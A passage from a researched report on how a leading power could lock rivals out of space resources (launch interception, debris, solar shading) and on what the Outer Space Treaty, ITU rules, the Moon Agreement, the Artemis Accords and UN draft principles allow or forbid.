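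Rivals could also attack the interceptors or the country that owned them. Stone and colleagues consider anti-satellite weapons and threats of war on Earth, and Parrack and Davidson add jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. Strikes on launch sites could be especially effective, because Starship depends on a few pads in Texas and Florida. A rival might therefore be able to stop everyone else's launches even if it could not protect its own rockets.

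### Why the United States might build the weapons and hold back

Interceptors that can stop cargo rockets can also stop some nuclear missiles, so they are dangerous even if nobody intends to lock others out of space. Nuclear deterrence requires each side to believe that the other could strike back after an attack. The American Security Project, a think tank, points out that a comprehensive defence in space would create an indirect incentive to strike first, because it could block the counterattack.

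According to FPRI's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025), China has invested in anti-satellite weapons and in an orbital bombardment system meant to get past any future defence in space. Nuclear powers also have weapons that stay inside the atmosphere, such as cruise missiles, which boost-phase interceptors in orbit would not stop. A country that destroyed another's rockets would therefore probably still face nuclear retaliation if the conflict escalated.

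American strategists have not agreed that they want to escape that situation. A workshop summary from CGSR (2025), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, finds a firmer political basis for defending the country against limited strikes, but no such basis for trying to negate the Russian and Chinese deterrents. It adds that Golden Dome could not protect the whole country completely.

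Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it. That seems the most likely outcome while space is worth little compared with the risk of nuclear war. Missile defence is reason enough to build the system, but shooting down another country's civilian rocket would be an attack on that country. Restraint would be harder if a rival were about to start industry in space that doubled every month, because the United States would then have a motive for preventive war. Even an unused system could influence negotiations, since rivals would know that their access to space depended on American restraint.

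### Why debris would probably not close the route

Filling the orbits around Earth with debris would be a cruder way to block launches. In a rough research note for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse considers how this could happen by accident or on purpose. In *Kessler syndrome*, collisions produce fragments that cause further collisions. Moorhouse thinks Kessler syndrome would more likely than not happen within ten years of an industrial explosion if collision avoidance and debris clean-up did not improve and operators kept breaking disposal rules.

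Debris could ruin low orbit for satellites without stopping anyone from leaving Earth, because a satellite stays among the debris for years while a departing rocket crosses it in about eight minutes. At present, debris would destroy roughly one launch in two million. In a pessimistic aftermath of Kessler syndrome, it would destroy about one in 200. With 50 times as much mass in orbit as in that pessimistic case, it would destroy 22% of launches, raising the cost of each successful launch by 28%.

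Someone who deliberately released fine grains could do more damage. By the note's formula, about 60,000 tonnes of grains would cause an average of ten collisions per launch, so only about one rocket in 22,000 would get through. That is around 400 Starship loads and four times the mass of everything now in orbit. The note gives the amount as 6,000 tonnes, or about 40 Starship loads, apparently because of a factor-of-ten error in converting kilograms to tonnes.

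Even this larger figure is based on the assumptions that all the grains are the most damaging size and that any hit destroys the rocket. Moorhouse expects the real requirement to be perhaps 10 to 1,000 times higher. The smallest grains also fall back to Earth soonest, so the attacker would have to keep replacing them.

Shielding has the largest effect on whether a leader could lock others out of space. A thin outer sheet can shatter a fast grain into a cloud that a second wall stops, and the International Space Station has relied on shields like this for more than two decades. Such shields would add weight to a rocket, but a country facing permanent exclusion would accept the extra weight. Larger objects are harder to shield against, but they are also easier to track.

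Payload inspection makes the attack hard to prepare in secret. Launch companies already check what they carry, and inspectors would easily recognise thousands of tonnes of sand or metal pellets. A leader could instead send the material from the Moon, where gravity is weaker. But loose grains would mostly miss low orbit, and steerable containers would need either fuel to slow down or several months of passes through the upper atmosphere. Other countries would have time to respond, and the attack would destroy the leader's own satellites in low orbit.

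### Taking the light before it reaches others

Once contestants build large swarms of solar collectors, one could deprive another of energy without interfering with its launches, because collectors near the Sun shade those farther out. An evenly spread swarm blocks little light while it is small, but one that caught half the Sun's output would halve the power of every collector farther out.

A leader could do more harm sooner by concentrating its collectors. A solid ring of them about 850,000 km wide, at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would completely hide the Sun from anything in the same plane at Earth's distance. The ring would cover only 0.74% of a full sphere of the same radius.

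A rival could avoid most of the ring's shade by tilting its collectors' orbits. At a tilt of seven degrees from the ring, the collectors would pass behind it twice per orbit and lose about 4% of their light. Earth couldn't avoid the shade this way, so deliberate shading would threaten people who stayed on Earth much more than it would threaten a competing swarm. Whoever controlled a ring that size could use the threat to coerce the people on Earth.

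The outer collectors would still receive the inner swarm's waste heat. Ordinary solar cells cannot use it, but heat engines could recover some of the energy. A contestant that wanted direct sunlight would have to move inside the leader's swarm, and the leader could then move farther in.

### How heat and materials limit a race inward

A full sphere around the Sun needs much less material if it is built closer in. At a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun, the asteroid belt could supply 850 grams per square metre of the sphere, compared with 8.5 at Earth's distance. If the machinery survived there, a leader could catch nearly all the Sun's light without dismantling a planet.

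Heat could destroy equipment at that distance. A dark plate would reach about 770°C, which is above aluminium's melting point of 660°C. Iron would melt at about a thirtieth of Earth's distance from the Sun. Mirrors absorb less light and could go closer, but the engines or cells they feed would still have to get rid of heat. NASA's Parker Solar Probe has gone to about a twentieth of Earth's distance, but only for short passes behind a carbon shield.

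Radiators can keep machinery cool closer to the Sun, but they use up the material that moving inward was supposed to save. At Earth's distance, a plate that radiates from both sides stays near 60°C without extra radiators. At Mercury's distance, it would need nearly seven times the radiating area to stay as cool, so the total area per watt would be about the same in both places.

Competition to get closer to the Sun therefore favours whoever can build machines that run hot. Ordinary silicon electronics save little material by operating closer than Earth's distance, while iron mirrors and high-temperature engines could benefit from going well inside Mercury's orbit. A competitor with better heat-resistant materials could get inside an established swarm and intercept its sunlight, so arriving first would not permanently secure the Sun's output.

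### How to tell that somebody is attempting exclusion

Nearly every step towards a lock-out also has an ordinary use, so an observer would have to compare what a leader builds with what that use requires.

| Activity | Ordinary purpose | What would suggest exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Filling an orbital band | Computing or communications | The owner leaves wide gaps and will not coordinate with newcomers |
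| Safety zones on the Moon | Keeping dust off equipment | Zones extend far beyond the reach of dust, around sites with little work under way |
| Selling launches | Sharing out a scarce service | Competitors pay more or wait longer for the same flight |
| Orbiting interceptors | Missile defence | Their orbits suit launch sites better than missile fields |
| Launching bulk material | Shielding or construction | The owner refuses inspection of fine-grained cargo |
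| Building collectors near the Sun | Power | The collectors crowd into a plane that a rival uses |

The interceptors' orbits could be especially good evidence of their purpose. China's large new missile fields lie near 40 degrees north, while its Wenchang launch site is at about 20 degrees. Interceptors that stayed within 20 degrees of the equator could reach rockets leaving Wenchang but would be too far away to stop missiles from those fields. Their owner could claim they were meant to stop missiles launched from submarines, so the number of interceptors would matter too.

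Weapons in orbit are weaker evidence. The United States confirmed in September 2026 that it has "on-orbit space control weapons" (Salter 2026, *The tragedy of the orbital commons*). The Space Force said they are meant to disrupt, degrade or even destroy an adversary's capabilities, which could mean attacking satellites in a war on Earth. Tests against long-burning cargo rockets, or a demand that other countries ask permission before launching, would be much clearer evidence of lock-out.

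Observers should also watch where the leader builds its interceptors. A country that launches them all from Earth remains vulnerable to strikes on its launch pads. If it began making them from lunar or asteroid material, it could maintain a blockade after losing those pads, and rivals would have much less time to respond.

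## Reading what space law lets a claimant take

A leader that kept rivals out by occupying the best places would want a legal case for staying there. Most of that case would depend on the Outer Space Treaty, which has more than 110 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. The 1967 treaty, published by the United Nations as the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, has 17 articles.

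### What a claimant's lawyer would find in the treaty

| Article | What helps a claimant | What helps its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| I | Every state may explore and use space | Use must benefit all countries, and everyone keeps free access to celestial bodies |
| II | No mention of material that a miner has removed | No national appropriation by sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means |
| IV | No ban on conventional weapons in orbit | No weapons of mass destruction in space, and no military bases or weapons tests on celestial bodies |
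| VI | Companies may operate if a state authorises and supervises them | That state is responsible for what they do |
| VIII | Owners keep their equipment, and the state that registered it keeps jurisdiction | Jurisdiction covers the equipment, not the ground under it |
| IX | Others must show due regard for the claimant's interests | The claimant must do the same, and consult before risking harmful interference |

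Article VI makes it hard to argue that a company may claim what a country may not, because it requires the company's home state to ensure that the company complies with the treaty. Some people still conclude that a company may, since Article II bars only "national" appropriation. Even if they are right, a company's claim to a piece of the Moon would be worth little unless a government enforced it, and that government would itself arguably be appropriating the ground.

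Article IV permits more weapons than its wording on peaceful purposes suggests. A country may put conventional interceptors in orbit, though shooting down another country's rocket would normally breach the UN Charter's ban on force, which Article III applies to space. Article IV bans military installations only on the Moon and other celestial bodies. A lunar factory that built interceptors would probably violate this ban, but a free-floating factory could build the same weapons from lunar metal.

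Article VIII is poorly suited to self-replicating industry. It protects ownership of "objects launched into outer space", including those constructed on a celestial body. If a robot in open space makes a collector out of asteroid metal, nobody has launched that collector. The robot's owner would surely claim to own it, but it is unclear which state would have to register it.

"Due regard" in Article IX is vague too. *Who Owns Outer Space?* (Byers and Boley, 2023) points out that the treaty does not define how much care "due regard" requires, or whether a state must change its plans after consulting. A rival can ask for talks under Article IX but cannot veto a project.

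### Whether selling asteroid metal is appropriation

The best argument for miners is that Article I allows use and Article II covers places, not material removed from them. US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Senate in 1979 that the non-appropriation principle applies to natural resources only while they are "in place". Supporters often compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns the fish it catches even though no country owns the water. They can add that states may generally do whatever international law does not forbid, so a gap in the treaty favours the miner.

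Opponents base their argument on the words "by means of use" and "by any other means". They argue that if using the ground cannot make it yours, digging it up should not do so either, and that a government cannot give a company ownership of something the government does not own. In August 1966, during the negotiations, a Belgian delegate noted that several delegations had, apparently without contradiction, taken "non-appropriation" to rule out private property titles as well as sovereignty.

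Byers and Boley conclude that the treaty leaves the dispute unsettled because it does not address who owns extracted material. They follow the standard steps for interpreting a treaty, from the ordinary meaning of its words to the parties' later practice. The negotiating record also suggests that the negotiators had not agreed on an answer. When a French delegate asked in 1966 whether "use" might include mining the Moon, the Soviet delegate replied that it would be unwise to look too far ahead.

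Practice since then does little to clarify what a claimant may take. Sotheby's sold three Soviet moon rocks for $442,500 in 1993 and again for $855,000 in 2018, but Byers and Boley found no sign that Moscow had approved either sale.

A UN working group is trying to fill the gap. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025), by the group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed, includes a possible clause under which extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", but lists it among provisions that lacked a common understanding. The clause still had that status in October 2025, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025).

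In April 2026 the group told its parent body that it was aiming for consensus by 2027 (recording of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*). That deadline looks optimistic, because the full committee has 110 member states and decides everything by unanimous consent. In June it failed to agree even on the report of its own meeting (Martinez 2026, *COPUOS at a turning point*). The principles would in any case be non-binding recommendations.

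### Countries that already allow it

Four countries have passed laws in favour of space mining. The American law of 2015 entitles citizens to own, use and sell the resources they obtain. Luxembourg followed in 2017. According to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, the United Arab Emirates passed a law in 2019 that anticipated mining but put off the licensing rules, then one in 2023 that guarantees property rights, including for foreign companies with a subsidiary there. Japan's law of 2021 lets companies extract and use resources with the government's permission.

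None of these laws can settle what the treaty means. The American law, *Asteroid resource and space resource rights* in the United States Code, covers only resources obtained in accordance with the country's "international obligations". If Article II forbids extraction, a miner has no rights under that law to what they extract. Byers and Boley add that four states cannot establish what all the parties agreed to, and that the other parties' reactions matter more.

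Some of those reactions are hostile. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, says the treaty's language appears inconsistent with these laws. Russia's government has been critical, and a Russian paper by Pavlova and Klyuchnikova, *International Legal and National Aspects of Regulation of Space Resource Extraction Activities*, argues that the laws create ownership in fact. A government that shares this view has good reason to object before the first large sale, because years of silence would strengthen the American reading.

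### How a country gets an orbital slot or a frequency

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) gives users of orbital slots and radio frequencies a recognised claim to protection from interference, but no country owns the slots or frequencies. An operator asks its government to file a plan, and the ITU publishes it. Governments whose networks might experience interference then negotiate technical changes, a step called coordination. Finally, the filing government notifies the ITU of the frequencies it will use, and the ITU enters them in its Master International Frequency Register.

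Priority generally goes to whoever files first, but in some frequency bands the ITU also reserves geostationary positions for every country, including those not ready to launch.

A filer must start using its frequencies within seven years of filing. ITU's *Non-geostationary satellite systems* lists further launch deadlines at nine, 12 and 14 years for large networks in certain bands, and China's recent filings face these deadlines. A filer that misses one of them keeps its claim only for a smaller network.

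The deadlines do little to discourage filing for satellites that may never fly. In *One million (paper) satellites*, Falle, Wright and colleagues (2023) counted filings for more than a million satellites in over 300 systems between 2017 and 2022. Some operators filed for more satellites than they needed, as insurance. A Canadian company that had launched about two dozen small satellites proposed another 100,000, according to the researchers' article in The Conversation, *Over the past six years, governments proposed launching over one million satellites*.

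Fees for large filings or a cap on filing size would help, but in *One million paper satellites*, Wright and Falle expect no change before the ITU's 2027 conference, and perhaps not until the 2031 one.

The larger gap for a claimant, which Starmind already benefits from, is that the rules allocate radio frequencies but not orbital space. Power Magazine notes that no binding rule limits how many satellites may occupy an orbital shell. A Dyson swarm that used lasers to communicate and transmit power would not need to queue for radio frequencies.

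### A company mines an asteroid until nothing is left

Suppose an American company mines an entire asteroid 100 metres across. The United States would have to authorise and supervise the work, and its 2015 law would recognise the company's ownership of the material. No treaty limits how much of an asteroid a miner may take.

The comparison with fishing is weakest when a company consumes an entire asteroid, because a crew that sells its catch does not use up the sea. A rival could argue that consuming the asteroid amounts to appropriating it, and that no one can have free access to an asteroid that no longer exists. The company might reply that a small rock is not a "celestial body", a term that the Outer Space Treaty does not define.

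Freeland and Ahmed's draft includes a possible duty to avoid destroying a celestial body, another provision on which there is no common understanding. States would have little need to debate that duty if they all thought the law already imposed it. The law therefore leaves the question open, which in practice lets the company go ahead. While work continues, the company could not lawfully stop a second miner from landing elsewhere on the asteroid and could only insist that the newcomer avoid harmful interference.

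### A state occupies the best peak on the Moon

A state that claimed the best-lit ridge near the Moon's south pole as national territory would plainly violate Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. A military base there would violate Article IV. But the state could lawfully build a solar power station on the ridge, keep jurisdiction over the station and run it for decades. Anyone who landed close enough to cover the panels in dust would risk breaching Article IX.

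Companies already expect to stay at one site. After Japan passed its space resources law, the lunar company ispace welcomed the prospect of operating "continuously in a fixed location on the Moon". Article II of the Outer Space Treaty rules out ownership "by means of use or occupation", so even a long stay should never give a company title to the site, but the treaty sets no date by which it must leave.

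Article XII opens installations on celestial bodies to representatives of other parties, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. This gives rivals a useful right, and a state that refused every visit would be in a weak position. The permitted size of a safety zone is less clear. Freeland and Ahmed's draft would allow temporary zones where safety requires them, but states have not agreed on that clause either. A zone a few hundred metres wide around working equipment is much easier to defend than one that covers the whole ridge.

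### A company catches 1% of the Sun's light

A company that wanted to collect 1% of the Sun's output would first need permission to mine the material for its collectors. At Mercury's distance from the Sun and one kilogram per square metre, the collectors would weigh about 4 × 10²⁰ kg, around a thousandth of Mercury's mass or a sixth of the asteroid belt's. The company would therefore face the dispute over extraction before any question about rights to sunlight.

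Collecting sunlight is an ordinary use of space. Nearly every satellite does it, and no government calls it appropriation. The International Space University's *Space Solar Power Program Final Report* (1992) concluded that both free use and non-appropriation apply to solar power satellites, so their operators may use an orbit but cannot own it. New rules might not change this, because bracketed wording in Freeland and Ahmed's draft would exclude solar energy and orbits from the definition of "space resources".

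Forethought's claim that someone could build self-replicating industry off Earth without "(arguably)" violating international law is therefore fair. It also extends to a small Dyson swarm, which no rule specifically forbids. The claim gets weaker as the swarm grows, because Article I gives all states free use of space "on a basis of equality". A swarm that left no sunlight for others would be very hard to reconcile with Article I, and a rival could call it appropriation "by any other means". The treaty sets no threshold between a small swarm and one that takes too much sunlight. Hurova (2026), in *Solar Farms in Orbit*, objects that freedom of use has become a pretext for ambitious satellite projects, and argues for assessing them against environmental law as well.

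If collectors taking even 1% of the Sun's light orbited closer to the Sun than Earth does and spread out evenly, they would cut the sunlight Earth absorbs by about 2.4 watts per square metre. That is around 60% of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, in the opposite direction, and would eventually cool the planet by very roughly 2°C. The company could avoid this by leaving a gap in the swarm to let sunlight reach Earth.

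The treaty protects rivals' solar collectors in space more clearly than farms on Earth. Under Article IX, a state must consult other states if it has reason to believe a project would harmfully interfere with their peaceful use of outer space. This would seem to cover shading another country's collectors but not its wheat, at least on a literal reading. The article also covers harm to Earth's environment, but only from bringing in extraterrestrial matter, which excludes harm from shading.

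A country that lost its harvest would have a better argument under *customary international law*, the rules that bind states because states consistently follow them as law. One such rule requires states to prevent activities under their control from doing significant environmental harm to other countries. Article III extends that rule to space, so the home state would have to take reasonable precautions. Leaving a gap in the swarm would be an obvious one.

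Compensation is less certain. Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes the launching state liable for damage its objects cause, and the Liability Convention of 1972 defines damage as harm to people or property. Ruined crops might count as damage, but a rival's lost electricity probably would not. No one has tested either claim. The main precedent is Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite that broke up over Canada in 1978. The Soviet Union later paid C$3 million. The swarm's owner could also argue that collectors made from asteroid metal have no launching state.

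### Who could enforce the rules

No court automatically hears disputes under the Outer Space Treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step* (2023) says that two rival claimants on the Moon would have no legal system to turn to. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction. The United States, Russia and China can each veto action by the UN Security Council.

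In practice, the most effective enforcer is the company's own government, which can refuse or revoke a licence. This works well against a reckless operator but badly when the government wants its company to win.

Other states can respond with *countermeasures*, which are normally illegal acts, such as breaking a trade agreement, that become lawful as a proportionate response to a breach. But states need a fairly clear breach to justify countermeasures, and the treaty's vague terms make one hard to show. Delay adds to the difficulty, because if the claimant's industry doubled every three months, it would grow 256-fold during a two-year dispute.

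### What leaving the treaty would change

Under Article XVI, a party's withdrawal takes effect one year after it gives written notice. That is a long time for an industry that doubles every month, but rivals would have the same year to prepare.

Withdrawing from the Outer Space Treaty would not free a state to annex the Moon. Pershing's *Interpreting the Outer Space Treaty's Non-Appropriation Principle* examines the principle as customary law, which a state cannot leave by giving written notice. The UN Charter, the Liability Convention and the ITU's rules would also apply, because they are separate agreements. The state would mainly escape duties that exist only in the treaty, such as opening its lunar stations to visitors.

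A claimant would therefore gain little by leaving the treaty. Giving notice would alarm its rivals a year before the withdrawal took effect, and the treaty's gaps already let it mine, occupy useful sites and build collectors while arguing that it has broken no rule.

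## Learning why shared regimes failed and which are pending

Governments have known about the gaps in the Outer Space Treaty for decades, and some have tried to settle who gets what before anyone could take it. The two boldest attempts date from the 1970s. One produced the Moon Agreement, which none of the three countries able to launch their own astronauts has joined. In the other, the Bogotá Declaration, a group of equatorial states claimed the parts of geostationary orbit above their territory, though none of them could reach that orbit with its own rockets. The texts now under discussion are much less ambitious, and most would not be legally binding.

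### The Moon Agreement and its missing formula

The *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) covers the Moon and every other celestial body in the solar system except Earth. Article 11 makes the Moon and its natural resources the "common heritage of mankind". Nobody may own those resources while they are in place, and the parties promise to set up an international regime to govern mining when it "is about to become feasible".

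Under Article 11, that regime would have provided for "equitable sharing" of the benefits of mining, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that had contributed to exploring the Moon. Few countries were in both groups, and the treaty has no formula for weighing one against the other. In 1979, a government could not tell from the treaty whether its miners would owe 1% of their output or half.

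Argentina had proposed the common heritage principle in 1970, and many developing countries supported it. The United States and the Soviet Union did not block the UN from adopting the final text by consensus, but neither signed it. LegaCarta's *Agreement governing the Activities of States on the Moon* attributes their refusal mainly to the words "common heritage".

In the United States, the L5 Society, which promoted space settlement, led a campaign against the agreement. It hired a lobbyist who had worked on the law of the sea, and argued that no company would invest in lunar mining if a future authority could take the profits. Governments were then negotiating such an authority for the deep seabed. The senior Democrat and senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee also opposed the agreement, and President Carter never signed it. In 2020 President Trump ordered the State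 Department to object whenever another country treated the agreement as customary law.

Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) argue that most criticism of the agreement was unjustified and that agreed rules would help to attract investment. They are partly right, because the agreement does not forbid mining before the regime exists. But a miner would have had to invest before knowing the terms, and the other parties would then have had a strong incentive to demand a large share. An agreement that fixed a percentage in 1979 might also have failed, but it would have given critics less to fear.

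An open-ended promise to share looked like a bad deal to the two superpowers because they already expected to be ahead when mining began. The timing should have made agreement easier, since nobody could mine the Moon yet and no company had profits to protect.

A United Nations paper counted 18 parties to the Moon Agreement in 2019. Saudi Arabia, one of the 18, signed the American-led Artemis Accords in 2022 and gave notice in January 2023 that it was leaving the Moon Agreement. Its withdrawal took effect a year later, leaving 17 parties. Saudi Arabia has since drafted national rules for extracting space resources. A country can join both agreements, as Australia has, but one that hopes to license miners gains little from promising to share when the leading space powers haven't promised the same.

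### Equatorial states claim an orbit

In the *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (1976), usually called the Bogotá Declaration, Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire claimed sovereignty over the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. Brazil is also listed as a signatory, though it attended as an observer. Anyone who wanted to keep a satellite above one of the claimant countries would have needed its permission. The parts above the open sea, which are most of the orbit, would have become common heritage.

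The claimants argued that the orbit exists only because of Earth's gravity and therefore belongs to Earth, not to outer space, which the Outer Space Treaty does not define. Gravity is a weak basis for ownership, since the Moon's orbit also depends on Earth's gravity. Other states considered the orbit part of outer space, where Article II of the treaty rules out sovereignty. At a 2015 ITU conference, 17 states, including the United States, Germany and Japan, stated for the record that the conference could not recognise the claims.

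The signatories' political complaint has held up better. They were describing soft lock-out when they called the existing use of the orbit a "technological partition", in which countries with satellites appropriated positions simply by filling them. Colombia made much the same complaint at the UN in April 2026, warning that those with the greatest capacity could achieve "de facto appropriation" of space resources.

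The claimants had little to bargain with, because they could neither launch satellites to the orbit nor remove those already there. *Equitable Access To Space* (Oberst, 2002) reports that ITU conferences debated the declaration in the 1980s but nobody took it seriously. Yet conferences in 1985 and 1988 produced the plan that reserves some geostationary positions for every country. Satellite operators need other countries not to interfere with their signals, so the latecomers could offer cooperation on radio use. A drafter who wants poorer countries to receive a share of the solar system would be wise to look for something similar that the leaders need from those countries.

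### Two groups for the Moon

The United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords in October 2020. The Accords are political commitments on civil space exploration. Signatories commit to sharing scientific data, helping astronauts in distress and telling one another where they are working. The Accords do not divide up any ice or money, but they affirm that extracting space resources is not inherently national appropriation, which the UN working group has been unable to agree on.

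Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory of the Artemis Accords on 19 October 2026 (Shaw 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). Albania, Croatia, Côte d'Ivoire and San Marino had joined shortly before (Dooren 2026, *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*). Most signatories cannot launch anything to the Moon, so the number measures diplomatic support. That support still matters to a mining company's lawyer, because 77 signatures are better evidence of how states read the Outer Space Treaty than four national mining laws, although they cannot settle its meaning for countries that haven't signed.

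China and Russia are the most important of those. In 2021 they agreed to build the International Lunar Research Station together and invited others to join. By April 2025 China counted 17 participating countries and international organisations, including Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa. Partners join a construction project and do not have to accept a common position on mining. Thailand and Senegal have joined both groups, so joining one does not rule out joining the other.

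The division would matter most if both groups wanted the same ridge near the Moon's south pole. An American operator could announce a safety zone there, and the other 76 signatories have promised to respect such zones if they are reasonable. China has made no such promise and would owe the operator only the "due regard" required by the Outer Space Treaty. Each side would therefore have a reason to set up equipment before they had settled who could use the ridge.

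### When a safety zone becomes property

Under the Accords, a *safety zone* is an area where an operation or an accident could reasonably cause harmful interference. The operator announces the zone, explains its size to any signatory that asks, and changes it as the work changes. Signatories notify the operator and coordinate with it before working inside the zone. The zone is supposed to end with the operation and to respect everyone's free access to the Moon.

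Landers need to keep their distance from existing equipment. When Apollo 12 landed about 160 metres from Surveyor 3, an old American probe, its exhaust sandblasted the probe. In 2011 NASA asked future landers to stay two kilometres away from the Apollo sites. A circular zone with that radius covers 12.6 square kilometres, more than 12 times the combined area of the Moon's best-lit ground. One zone could not cover all of that ground, because it is scattered, but could easily cover a whole ridge.

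A landowner can normally keep others out, stay indefinitely and sell the land. A zone's operator can do none of these things on paper, but in practice a newcomer would have to coordinate with an operator that knows its own equipment best and can object that almost any nearby activity is risky. If a zone lasts as long as the operation, it can last for decades. The operator could not sell the zone, but it could sell the company that runs the mine, and the buyer would continue the operation.

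How close a safety zone comes to property depends on what is inside it and whether newcomers have anywhere else to go. A zone around a two-week experiment on an ordinary plain deprives others of almost nothing, but one around a permanent power station on one of the few sunlit ridges could give its operator most of the benefits of ownership, even if everybody followed the Accords. The most useful limit would be a rule letting newcomers land outside the zone and drive in, because the dust from landing rockets is a good reason to keep them away but seldom a reason to keep out a slow rover.

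The law of the sea limits safety zones around offshore platforms to 500 metres. The Accords set no such limit, and adding one would not be enough for self-replicating industry. If every machine had its own zone with a two-kilometre radius, three million machines could cover the Moon, and a single machine could produce that many in fewer than 22 doublings. Cutting the radius to 500 metres would delay this by only four doublings. A limit on each operator's total area would work much better.

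### The building blocks from The Hague

A working group of experts from governments, companies and universities tried to fix the Moon Agreement's main defect by telling miners in advance what they would get. It met in The Hague from 2016 and in November 2019 adopted 20 "building blocks" for an international framework.

Under this scheme, an operator would register a site and receive a *priority right*, the first claim to search or mine there. The right would have a maximum area and duration, and other countries would recognise it. The operator would own what it extracted. Countries would share benefits through training, joint projects and perhaps an international fund, but the scheme would not require payments.

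This gives investors far more certainty than the Moon Agreement does, but it gives poorer countries a weaker claim to income. It handles scarce sites better than a safety zone does because the right expires on a known date. The maximum area and duration have yet to be set, and choosing them would revive much of the old argument.

The Hague group had no authority to bind anyone. In April 2026 the Netherlands recommended its work to the UN as a starting point and asked for further work on priority rights, registration and dispute settlement. At the same session, Iran warned that parallel processes run by only some states could fragment space governance. That objection also applies to the Accords, so the UN committee is the only forum that nearly everyone accepts.

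### What the UN working group has produced

The committee created its working group on space resources in 2021 and gave it a five-year plan in 2022. According to the UN space office (UNOOSA) page *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the group's tasks include studying existing law, drafting a first set of recommended principles, and suggesting further work, which may cover benefit sharing.

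A United Nations transcript of the April 2026 session shows how far apart the members still were.

| Who | What they asked for |
|---|---|
| United States | Short, non-binding principles; no talks on sharing benefits before large-scale extraction |
| Russia | A definition of space resources that includes orbits and energy; no special zones; no national laws that allow appropriation of extracted minerals |
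| China | Benefit sharing and a register of operations |
| G77 and China, a bloc of developing countries | Equitable access, and possibly an international instrument for commercial activity |
| Canada | Recognition that most states never accepted "common heritage" |

On benefits, the United States argues that nobody yet knows what mining will produce or cost. This is true, but waiting to find out means negotiating after somebody has profits to defend, when agreement would probably be harder. Countries that hold back in the meantime may fall behind. Brazil has a law that foresees the use of space resources, but it told the session that it would not write detailed rules before a broad international understanding existed. Saudi Arabia was already consulting the public on rules of its own.

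Even the wording of the principles is in dispute. Britain wanted "should" instead of "shall" throughout, so that nobody could mistake the principles for obligations, and said it considered "will" even weaker.

The 2026 session produced no agreed principles. The working group held four formal and four informal meetings and decided to work through the text in order: preamble, definitions, then principles. Its chair told the United Nations subcommittee that the next steps were a consolidated draft in all official UN languages by early September and up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September.

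The plan for 2027 is to finish the principles, get the committee's consensus on them, and possibly send them to the General Assembly for a resolution. The committee also has to adopt the group's final report. Any member could block either decision. Even consensus would not guarantee much, since the same committee reached consensus on the Moon Agreement.

The principles would probably leave the hardest questions for later. The July 2025 draft by Freeland and Ahmed lists 15 subjects that states might take up when they revise the principles, including benefit sharing, liability, the transfer of ownership, the size of safety zones and a procedure for settling disputes. States had not even agreed to include the list.

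### Whether these texts could cope with very fast growth

None of the four texts has a rule about how fast an industry may grow or how large a share of the solar system one actor may take.

| Text | Self-replicating industry | Removing a whole asteroid | Capturing sunlight on a large scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Agreement | No rule on growth | Left to a regime that does not exist | Unclear |
| Artemis Accords | Zones around operations, with no limit on their number | No limit on the amount extracted | No specific rule |
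| Hague building blocks | Maximum area and duration for each priority right | Ownership of extracted material, with no overall limit | Covered only at "unique and scarce locations" |
| UN draft of July 2025 | Possible later rules on registering machines built in space | Disputed duty to avoid destroying a celestial body | Disputed wording would exclude it |

The UN draft comes closest to dealing with self-replicating industry. One of the 15 subjects it leaves for later is a register of objects that operators build in space from space resources, which could close the Outer Space Treaty's gap on objects that nobody launched. A register would not slow anyone down, but it would show rivals how fast an industry was growing, which they would need to know before they could enforce any limit. Another member proposed that states consider creating an international body to ensure compliance.

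For asteroids, the draft's restoration rule, on which members broadly agreed, is stricter than its disputed clause on destruction. It would require states to restore the areas they had worked to their original condition, as far as practicable, once they had finished. A miner who had turned an asteroid into solar collectors could not restore it, and could argue that restoration was impracticable. An industry that kept expanding might never finish, so the duty might never begin.

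Sunlight has the weakest legal coverage. The Moon Agreement applies to celestial bodies throughout the solar system, so a literal reader could argue that the Sun's energy is common heritage too, though the negotiators do not seem to have planned for that. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 study of solar power satellites, found that an Austrian draft of the agreement proposed no rules for solar energy. Among the current proposals, Russia's definition, which includes "energy, and different forms of radiation", would do most to bring a Dyson swarm within the principles. If states accepted it, they would still have to decide how much sunlight one actor could take.

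Slow negotiation is a problem even if the wording improves. The working group's plan allows five years for non-binding principles. An industry that doubled every year would grow 32-fold in that time. One that doubled every month could build a 0.1% swarm before the group finished.

A binding treaty would take longer. At the April session, the Maldives offered the UN agreement on marine life in international waters as a precedent and as proof that states could deliver such a treaty "in our lifetime". The UN began work on that agreement in 2004, and it entered into force in January 2026. If work on a space treaty started in 2028 and took as long, the treaty would enter into force around 2050. That might be early enough if AGI arrived in 2050, but not if it arrived in 2030.

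Negotiators could save some of this time by agreeing on limits that take effect automatically when an operator passes a measured threshold, such as a certain mass of processed rock or area of collectors. The Moon Agreement, by contrast, obliges the parties only to start setting up a regime when mining is "about to become feasible", and they would first have to agree that this point had been reached.

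## Judging whether rivals would divide the resources or fight

Without agreed rules for dividing the resources, rivals would have to settle their claims by bargaining or by force. Because war destroys things that both sides want, they could keep more by agreeing to roughly the division they expect a war to produce. Political scientists who study war therefore ask why rivals sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

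### Why a deal nearly always exists

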